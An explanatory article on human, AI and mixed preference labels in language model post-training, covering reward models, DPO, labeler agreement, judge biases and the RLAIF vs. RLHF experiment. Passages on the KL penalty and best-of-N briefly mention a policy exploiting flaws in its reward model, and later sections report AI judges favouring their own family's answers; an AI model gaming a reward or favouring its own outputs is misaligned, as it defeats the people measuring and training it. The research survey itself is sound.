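# Human, AI and mixed preference data in language model post-training: what the comparisons show

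## Preference labels and where human judgement enters training

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of pieces. The resulting model can continue a passage but has not been trained to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn such a model into a usable assistant.

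Much of post-training uses preference data, meaning judgements about which of two answers is better. These judgements can come from people, another AI, or both. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of the same judgement from a strong AI model at under a cent. Developers therefore have a financial reason to ask how much human judgement they need.

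### From example answers to preferences

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. This teaches the question-and-answer format and much of the basic behaviour, and the SFT model is the usual baseline for what follows. But there is no single correct tone or degree of caution for a writer to demonstrate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

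A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. The labeler, who marks the preferred answer, may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that compares or scores answers.

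In the classic method, the labeled pairs then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The reward model stands in for the labeler because people can't judge every answer the system produces during training. The language model, called the policy, is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge supplies the labels or the reward.

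Some newer post-training methods do not use preference labels. For mathematics or code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and the result can serve as the reward. Preference labels matter for tasks where no such check exists.

### What one label does

To train a reward model, developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the labeler prefers the chosen answer as

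$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where each *r* is a score from the reward model. Only the gap between the scores counts; adding ten to both changes nothing. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The model already ranks the pair correctly, with moderate confidence, and training widens the gap a little.

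If the label is flipped, perhaps because the labeler's knowledge was out of date or they clicked the wrong button, the gap becomes 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, and the loss rises to 1.17. The strength of the push that one pair exerts on the score gap equals one minus the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. That is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the wrong one, in the opposite direction. So at this point in training, the wrong label pushes more than twice as hard as the correct one, because the model gave the wrong choice a lower probability.

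A single mistake matters little among thousands of pairs, but the effect of many mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. Say 90% of competent labelers would choose Ramaphosa. The loss is smallest when σ(gap) equals 0.9, which means a gap of about 2.2. If 10% of the labels flip at random, the observed share falls to 82% and the gap shrinks to about 1.5. The ranking stays correct, and more labels make the estimate more stable. But if 60% of the labelers believe that Zuma is still in office, the gap settles at about −0.4, which reverses the ranking, and more labels from the same source only make that wrong estimate more stable. When AI labels differ systematically from what people would have chosen, the error is called label bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, which would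 make human errors less harmful.

### From scores to a policy, with or without a reward model

The standard objective for training the policy is the expected score from the reward model minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for differing from the SFT model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy may drift away from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

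Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shortcut. The objective has an exact solution: the best policy takes the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation round and the score can be read off the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x$$

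The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply straight to the policy:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

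Training directly on a preference pair raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. The arithmetic for a flipped label is the same, but the wrong label now affects the policy directly. In RLHF, the label first trains a reward model, which may average out some of the damage across similar pairs.

Many labeler comparisons use DPO because it takes little compute. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better, though he thinks the data often matters far more than the algorithm. A comparison of labelers should use the same algorithm throughout.

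### Prompts, answers and labels

A preference dataset contains prompts, answers and labels, and it is easy to change all three and credit the result to only one. For example, two widely used datasets are Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which has human labels on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels on answers from a pool of different language models. If a policy trained on UltraFeedback outperforms one trained on hh-rlhf, the cause may be the AI labels, a wider range of prompts or better answers.

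In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels, prompts and answer pairs each contribute to preference training. They started from one SFT model with 8 billion parameters, collected answers from 17 open models, and trained with plain DPO, varying one ingredient at a time. Averaged over six benchmarks, a better labeling method added 1.78 points, better prompts 1.07, and better answer pairs 2.46. All the labelers were AI models, so these results cannot rank human against AI labelers, but they do show that an uncontrolled difference in answers could easily outweigh a real difference between labelers.

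A fair test of two labelers therefore gives both the same prompts and the same pairs of answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) includes such a test, comparing two policies whose training differs only in how closely the AI labels agree with human ones. When He and colleagues compared two AI labelers, both scored the same four answers per prompt, but each labeler's scores then determined which answers formed a pair. The pairs could therefore differ, so part of the measured effect may come from pair selection.

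In some recent datasets, the preference label depends only on which model wrote each answer. Lambert notes that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family, so no labeler compared the answers.

### Where human judgement gets in

The plainest arrangement has people label every pair. The human share, the fraction of pairs that people labelled, is then 100%.

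A developer can also pay for human labels on some pairs and have an AI judge label the rest. The developer may divide the pairs by subject matter or by difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic divided them by subject matter in its early RLAIF work, taking harmlessness labels from an AI but keeping human labels for helpfulness. When the split is by difficulty, people label the pairs on which the judge is least reliable.

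Human labels can also affect training indirectly, through the judge. Developers may fine-tune the judge on them, include a few in its prompt as worked examples, or use them only to choose its prompt. This last use is easy to overlook, because a developer can choose the prompt this way and still report a training set with no human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* scored prompts for its AI labeler by how often the labeler's choices matched human choices, and the best prompts beat the plain ones by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task.

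Human judgement can also enter training through written principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, people write general rules and an AI judge applies them to particular answers, so people exercise their judgement once, in advance, instead of pair by pair. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes the choice of principles, which can reflect the designers' own preferences, from their application, in which the judge draws on how people used words like "harmful" in its pretraining data. If a rule is vague, the judge's decisions depend mostly on that data and less on what the people who wrote it intended.

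The last source of human judgement is the human material in the judge's own training. Every judge learned from text that people mostly wrote, and the strong ones have usually had preference training too. GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, is one of the systems that Wang and colleagues list as products of RLHF. The people who labelled comparisons for OpenAI while it built GPT-4 therefore had some influence on every UltraFeedback label, even though they saw none of the pairs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) says more generally that reward-based methods base their signal on either human-labelled data or models that simulate it.

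So a "pure AI" dataset contains no new human labels, but it still carries human signal through the judge that labelled it. The phrase means that the developer bought no human comparisons for this dataset. An experiment with such data can measure the value of one more human label when the judge has already learned from a great many. It provides very little evidence about how a judge would perform if it had never seen a human preference.

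*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites work suggesting that many of the gains from RLAIF come from using an AI judge far more capable than the policy it trains. Using such a judge is closer to having a strong model teach a weak one than to replacing human opinion cheaply, and the gains from it should shrink as the policy catches up with the judge.

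### Which measure grades what

Researchers report their results in four main ways, two of which grade the reward model and two the policy.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | Share of held-out preference pairs on which the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score | The reward model |
| Best-of-N selection | Draw N answers per prompt from an unchanged policy, keep the one with the highest score, and have people or an AI judge rate the answers kept | The reward model, through the answers it selects |
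| Win rate | Share of prompts on which a person or an AI judge prefers the policy's answer to a baseline's answer | The policy |
| Automatic benchmark score | Result on a fixed set of test prompts, which a program checks or an AI judge grades | The policy |

Accuracy is easy to measure, but its ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree with each other. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports that two people agree 73 to 77% of the time on a well-known set of human comparisons of summaries. If two people label independently and agree on 75% of pairs, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match one person's label at most about 85% of the time, and as little as 75% if some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips. An accuracy in the high seventies on such data may therefore be close to the maximum.

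Best-of-N tests the reward model under mild optimization pressure, since it keeps only the answers the model scores highest. As N grows, so does the chance of selecting an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model.

A win rate can only be interpreted relative to its baseline. A rate of 50% means the two models are preferred equally often, and under the Bradley-Terry model 69% corresponds to a score gap of 0.8, as in the worked example. Two policies that each beat the SFT model 70% of the time may still be unequal when compared directly. Automatic benchmarks are convenient, but when an AI judge does the grading, the results also reflect that judge's biases.

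A labeler's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on its labels can also rank labelers in opposite orders. He and colleagues compared a specialised reward model, which scored 94.3 on the public test RewardBench, with a general chat model acting as judge, which scored 84.0. The policy trained on the chat model's labels did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. DPO trained both policies on fixed pairs, and neither was optimised against a reward model, so the usual explanation for such reversals cannot be the main one here. That explanation, set out by Liu and colleagues, is that the policy learns to write answers unlike those in the preference data, where the reward model is no longer as accurate. He and colleagues suspect instead that RewardBench undervalues general chat models as judges. Shared preferences between the AI labeler and AI graders might explain some of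 the gap, but the benchmarks also covered mathematics and coding, where such preferences should matter less. Whatever the cause, the more accurate labeler did not produce the better policy, so a study that measures only accuracy has not yet shown which labeler to use.

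## How human and AI labels differ before any training

Researchers can compare labelers without training a model by giving people and an AI judge the same items and counting how often their choices match. This shows where human and AI judgments differ and whether the differences look random or systematic, but not which labels produce the better policy.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two labelers give the same answer. Its weakness is that labelers also match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two labelers would reach if each kept their usual proportions of answers but ignored the content:

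$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people label 100 preference pairs. Each picks the first answer half the time, and they match on 75 pairs. Chance alone would give 50 matches, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50. Suppose the same two people then check 100 answers against a safety rule. Each passes 90 answers, and they match on 90. Chance alone would give 82 matches (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.44. They match more often on the safety checks, but mainly because almost every answer passes.

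A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, researchers call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. On a graded scale, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The quadratic version counts a four-step disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-step disagreement.

### Agreement by type of task

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, people and AI judges agree most where a written rule decides the answer. *MKA* (2026) covers factual checks on professional tasks, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers and an AI judge marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a rubric. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether each of 30 model answers committed a specified violation. Other studies measured agreement on overall quality. In *GDPval*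 (2025), experts compared a model's documents, spreadsheets and other work products with a human professional's. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, language-technology researchers compared answers to general chat prompts.

| Task | Source | People with each other | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual pass/fail checks | *MKA* | 99.8% (κ 0.996) | 96.2% (κ 0.91) |
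| Exam answers, by rubric | *BLUEX v2* | 94.5% (κ 0.82) | 87.0–89.5% (κ 0.64–0.69) |
| Specified violations | *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% (κ 0.76) | 86.7% (κ 0.71) |
| Professional work products | *GDPval* | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| General chat answers | Awuni and colleagues | 66.5% (κ 0.48) | 57.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last two studies allow ties and GDPval gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie. But in the first four rows, the AI judge's agreement rate is 2 to 8 points below people's, while agreement between people falls by 29 points from factual checks to professional work. Agreement seems to depend more on the task than on whether the labeler is a person or an AI. Developers need preference labels where no program can check the answer, and most of those tasks are like the ones near the bottom of the table.

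The 57.1% in the last row is the rate of agreement with the human consensus. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 42.1%. The judges were older open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), so the figure is a poor guide to the strongest judges of 2026. The choice of judge matters. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 AI judges agreed with human scores about as well as people agreed with each other, at an average kappa of 0.80.

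Creative quality is even harder to agree on. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares an AI judge's choices with a human reviewer's on 30 pairs of texts. The two agreed on which text followed the instructions better in 19 pairs (63.3%), but on which was better written in only 12 (40.0%, with a kappa of 0.08). On coding tasks such as web pages and games, *CriterAlign* (2026) puts an AI judge's agreement with human preferences at about 60%.

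Some studies compare the AI judge with the majority vote of human raters, which makes its agreement look higher than a comparison with individual raters would. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), AI labels matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.52 among the raters. This gap doesn't show that the AI labels better than a person, because a majority cancels some individual mistakes. One person compared with a majority of others would probably also score above 0.52.

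When human and AI labels disagree, the AI label is not always wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports a test on qualitative coding, the work of tagging text with themes. Where the human and AI codes differed, experts chose between them without knowing which was which. In 515 decisive comparisons, they preferred the human code 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The result may not hold for preference pairs, because tagging themes leaves less room for taste.

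More worryingly, AI judges agree with each other more than they agree with people. For *NormasTCU* (2026), people and AI models judged how relevant documents were to search queries. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between people, from 0.63 to 0.91 between AI labelers, and from 0.32 to 0.53 between an AI and a person. The top of the AI range comes from one model under two prompts, so it exaggerates how alike separate models are. Still, label bias would produce this pattern, in which each group is fairly consistent internally but agreement between the groups is low. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found a practical consequence for advertising inside chatbot answers, where a majority vote of eight AI judges predicted human preferences less well than one small judge trained on human preferences.

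### Careful human labelling: HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an example of careful human labelling. It has 40,476 samples, built from prompts in two public collections of real chatbot conversations and paired answers from a pool of 17 models. Three to five people labelled each sample independently. They rated each pair on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also reject both answers as invalid.

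More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, in four pools. The 4,918 science and engineering samples went to people with relevant degrees, the 8,857 coding samples to people with software engineering experience, and the 8,063 multilingual samples to fluent speakers. A general pool handled the other 18,638. Labelers could search the internet to check facts, but the rules banned language model tools. Otherwise, a labeler could submit a chatbot's choice, and the dataset would contain AI labels mistaken for human ones.

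The reported quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.890 overall and 0.857 for the multilingual pool, the lowest of the four. Both figures are far higher than those for open-ended tasks in the table, probably in large part because of filtering. Before computing kappa, Wang and colleagues dropped every sample that any labeler had marked invalid. They then kept only the three labels per sample that agreed most, and discarded the sample if those three were more than two points apart.

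Selecting labels in this way raises agreement even when the labels carry no information. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two answers, at least three always choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar labels produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker but still present on HelpSteer3's six-point scale. If four people give −2, 1, 1 and 2, the filter removes the −2, and the sample is counted as near-unanimous even though one person firmly preferred the other answer.

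*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which covers HelpSteer3's predecessor, reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. Applying nearly the same filter as HelpSteer3 raised it to 0.843, and dropping samples with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's recruitment was stricter, so its raw agreement may well have been higher than 0.489, but its 0.890 measures how consistent the labels are after filtering, not how often two qualified people agree. The filter also removes some pairs on which competent people disagree for good reasons, so a model trained on the remainder sees fewer examples where tastes differ.

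Groups of human labelers also differ from each other, so a comparison between human and AI labels may depend on which group is used. The labelers managed by Scale AI, who handled general, science and coding prompts, mostly gave firm preferences, while those managed by Translated, who handled multilingual prompts, mostly gave mild ones. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the companies trained their labelers differently or the multilingual prompts were easier.

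### What biases each labeler

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. The usual test shows the judge each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues found that the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random guessing would change it in about half, so a higher rate requires a systematic preference for one position. Stronger judges show less of this bias but still have some. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, and across 21 judges it ranges from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The favoured position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

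Averaging an AI judge's verdicts over both answer orders cancels its position bias, but it also turns every pair whose verdict flips with the order into a tie, discarding any real preference the judge had. People show a smaller effect. The HelpSteer2 labelers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of samples and the first in 36.5%, and that gap may only reflect stronger models happening to supply more of the second answers.

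Length is harder to interpret. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 real clinical questions from US physicians. The same models then ranked all the answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. This alone does not establish a bias, because a longer medical answer may be more complete and the physicians' blind review was unfinished. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which judges still gave high scores to long answers that researchers had paired with unrelated questions, which completeness can't explain.

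In the same study, Ansari and colleagues measured whether judges favour their own answers by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. This comparison avoids mistaking quality for bias, since some models do write better answers. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, even though the names were hidden. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Awuni and colleagues found a related effect between models of the same family. Each family's answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in that family than from the other judges, and the effect did not shrink when they controlled for which answer people had preferred.

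Other researchers think much of this apparent self-preference is an artefact of measurement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work attributed almost 90% of apparent self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Chae and colleagues also ran their own test, in which the models wrote nothing. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story constraints from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored their own and one another's sets. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. No self-preference remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity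 of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

When Chae and colleagues removed each model's wording, the bias disappeared. Awuni and colleagues kept the wording and found that a judge assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from its own family. Adding that familiarity to their statistical model cut the family effect by 61%. The most likely explanation for both results is that judges favour text phrased the way they would phrase it. Preference pairs include the wording of each answer, so this bias affects a dataset whenever its answers come from the judge's own family or from models trained to imitate it.

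Human labelers have their own weaknesses. They may lack the expertise to tell a correct proof from a plausible one, a problem HelpSteer3's hiring rules are meant to address. Expectations can also distort ratings: *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that users' evaluations of language models reflect what they expected more than how the models performed. Its independent raters, who typically spent a minute or two on each submission, agreed weakly, with a mean correlation of 0.28 for outreach messages and 0.23 for invented acronyms. More thorough grading is expensive. GDPval's experts spent 109 minutes on average on a first grading, at a cost of about $86 in wages. The tasks are too different to isolate the effect of haste.

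A preference for confident answers is harder to measure, because the researcher needs confident answers whose errors are already known. It would follow from the other two weaknesses, though, because a labeler who lacks the time or knowledge to check a claim can judge it by little except how it sounds.

### AI preference against real votes

In all the comparisons so far, researchers asked people for their opinions. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared AI judgement with what people do unprompted. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Raw vote counts depend heavily on how many people saw the question, so they ranked answers only against others to the same question. They then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

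They then tested whether AI judges could recover the ranking of real answers to each question. The average rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was −0.13 for ChatGPT, −0.08 for DeepSeek, about 0 for Llama and 0.18 for Claude. None of the four beat a simple predictor built on text embeddings, which reached 0.21. The best judge identified the top answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

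In a second test, four families of models wrote answers aimed at each engagement level. Zhang and colleagues scored all the answers, real and generated, for logic, emotional appeal and expressiveness, using a language model whose scores correlated at 0.95 with human scores on a subset of 100 questions. In answers aimed at higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. In the real answers, engagement had a weak negative correlation with explicit logic and a positive one with emotional appeal and expressiveness. A predictor trained on the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (0.95) but failed to rank real ones (−0.07).

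The study's human evaluation gives some reason to doubt that AI labels misrepresent what people want. One hundred people saw AI answers beside matched real ones. In 134 comparisons, they preferred the plain AI answer 60.4% of the time, even though they judged it the less human-looking of the two 93.3% of the time. Asking both questions on one screen may have influenced the replies. Still, people placed in a labeler's position chose AI answers that real voting patterns would seem to count against. Votes and side-by-side preferences measure different things, and ranking answers by votes within a question doesn't remove some accidental influences on attention, such as which answer appeared first. The study is therefore good evidence that AI judges predict popularity poorly, but much weaker evidence that they are poor substitutes for human preference labelers.

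### When the yardstick has the same bias

An evaluation can favour one kind of labeler because the same kind of labeler chose the correct answers. RewardBench, a public test of reward models, has this problem in its Chat-Hard category, where the model must tell a great answer from a good one. People chose the correct answers in three of the category's subsets, and GPT-4 chose them in the other three. Wang and colleagues noticed the split when their HelpSteer2 reward model, trained on human labels, scored 85.7 on the category, against 91.4 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included some that GPT-4 had judged.

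| Chat-Hard subset | Who set the correct answer | HelpSteer2 model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The gap between the two models is at most 2.2 points where people set the answers and between 10.8 and 19.2 points where GPT-4 did. Wang and colleagues offer the GPT-4 training data as one possible explanation. The models also differ in size, base model and the rest of their data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But the gap is much larger where GPT-4 set the answers, as that explanation predicts. Anyone comparing human with AI labels on the full category would credit the AI labels with several points that may reflect only agreement with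 GPT-4's opinions.

Benchmarks for policies can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues evaluated their HelpSteer2 policies on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, which all used GPT-4-Turbo as the grader. A policy trained on GPT-4 labels learns to write what GPT-4 favours, including any quirks of length or phrasing, and a closely related grader then rewards those quirks as quality. The possible distortion is large compared with reported differences between models. Awuni and colleagues found an average same-family advantage of 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbours in the AlpacaEval top ten they examined was 1.09. GDPval's automatic grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it assessed the more capable OpenAI models. This may be partly because strong models' work is harder to grade, since the experts also agreed less with each other on it.

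The safest remedy is blind evaluation by people who had no part in producing the training labels. They compare the two policies' answers in random order, without knowing which labels each policy was trained on, and they need enough expertise and time to check the content. GDPval's comparisons by working professionals come close to this. The evaluators' independence matters as much as their being human. If the same pool of people, under the same guidelines, labels the training data and grades the results, the policy trained on human labels gains the same advantage that a policy trained on GPT-4 labels gets from GPT-4 grading.

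For mathematics and code, checking answers with a program removes the problem. Where researchers can't afford to have people grade every pair, they should choose an AI grader from a different model family than the labeler, show it each pair in both orders, and have people grade a random subset blind. If the people rank the two policies differently from the AI grader on that subset, the AI grades on the rest can't establish which labeler was better.

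## Replacing human labelers with AI while all else stays fixed

The best-known experiment designed to change only the labeler is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, published in 2023 and revised in 2024. For each of three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), Harrison Lee and colleagues trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, and people then graded the results. The models are several generations old, but Liu and colleagues still cite the experiment in their 2026 survey for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue at a much lower cost.

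### The Google experiment step by step

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label pairs that people had already labelled. The pairs were 92,000 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI and more than 40,000 comparisons for each dialogue task from Anthropic's hh-rlhf.

The best prompt for summaries began with a description of a good summary, covering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It then gave the Reddit post, the two candidate summaries and a request to explain which was better. The researchers appended the model's explanation to the prompt, added "Preferred Summary=" and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token.

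When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position in 18% of pairs. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the model gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Averaging produces a soft label of "60% A, 40% B", which a reward model can train on directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for this pair is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a hard label of "A", the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on the pair always favors a wider gap.

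The reward models and policies were versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the experiment. After reinforcement learning, people ranked the answers of several policies to the same prompt, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many pairs of answers were equally safe.

The swap was imperfect in three ways. The AI labels were soft and the human labels hard, so the AI arm had more information per pair. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different checkpoints, though each used the one that gave it higher accuracy on held-out human preferences. The researchers chose which version of each policy to evaluate partly by asking a language model to compare its answers with the SFT model's, so an AI judge had some influence even on the human-label policy. None of these problems looks large, but each could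 move a win rate by a point or two, which is about the size of the gaps at issue.

Length also matters, because raters tend to prefer longer answers. The AI-label policy's summaries averaged 164 characters, the human-label policy's 161 and the SFT model's 132. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for two answers of equal length.

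| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy beats SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-label policy beats SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-label policy beats human-label policy | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On summaries, the policies trained on human and AI labels each lose more than half of their advantage over the SFT model when a regression adjusts for length. The adjustment is rough because it assumes the regression correctly models how length affects choices. But it treats both policies the same way, and the gap between them stays small.

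On the harmless dialogue task, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained with AI labels, compared with 76% from the policy trained with human labels and 64% from the SFT model. This difference is statistically significant.

### How close the near-tie is

Lee and colleagues describe the policies trained on AI and human labels as equally preferred for summarization and helpfulness because neither head-to-head win rate differs significantly from 50%. But a non-significant result only means that chance could easily have produced a gap of that size, and a small study can miss a real difference.

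The more useful figure is the margin of error. For a win rate *p* measured on *n* independent judgements, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The researchers report a total of about 2,000 rated prompts across all their evaluations, with three raters each, but don't break it down by task. They compared win rates of 71% and 68% over the SFT model and found p = 0.07, which implies roughly 1,500 judgements behind each win rate. That would fit 500 prompts with three raters each. Because both win rates are rounded, the true number of judgements could be anywhere from about 900 to 3,500.

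If all 1,500 judgements were independent, the margin of error on a 50% win rate would be 2.5 points. But three people reading the same two summaries often agree, so their judgements carry less information than three judgements on different prompts. If they always agreed, the effective sample size would be 500, the number of prompts, and the margin would be 4.4 points. The actual margin is between the two. Using the wider margin, the AI-label policy's true win rate against the human-label policy on summaries could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 54%. For the length-corrected win rate of 47%, the range is about 43% to 51%.

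This rules out a large human advantage on these tasks, such as 60 to 40, but not a modest one. To show that two policies are equivalent, a researcher would choose the largest gap that doesn't matter in practice and check that the whole confidence interval falls within it. The raw summarization result would pass with a tolerance of five points but fail with two. Detecting a true split of 52 to 48 with 80% probability takes about 4,900 independent judgements, several times the number implied by the p-value.

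The win rates also varied between experiments in the same paper. In a separate experiment, raters again compared the policy trained on the standard AI labels for summaries with the SFT model, and the policy's win rate was 67% instead of 71%. This four-point difference between two measurements of the same recipe is twice the gap between AI and human labels in the main result.

### Smaller labelers and direct rewards

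PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy it helped to train, so Lee and colleagues also tried a labeler of the policy's own size, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Its labels matched human labels on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the order of the summaries was swapped. Yet the policy trained on its labels beat the SFT model 68% of the time (the figure in the comparison above), which is not significantly below the 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels. At equal length, both policies beat the SFT model 59% of the time.

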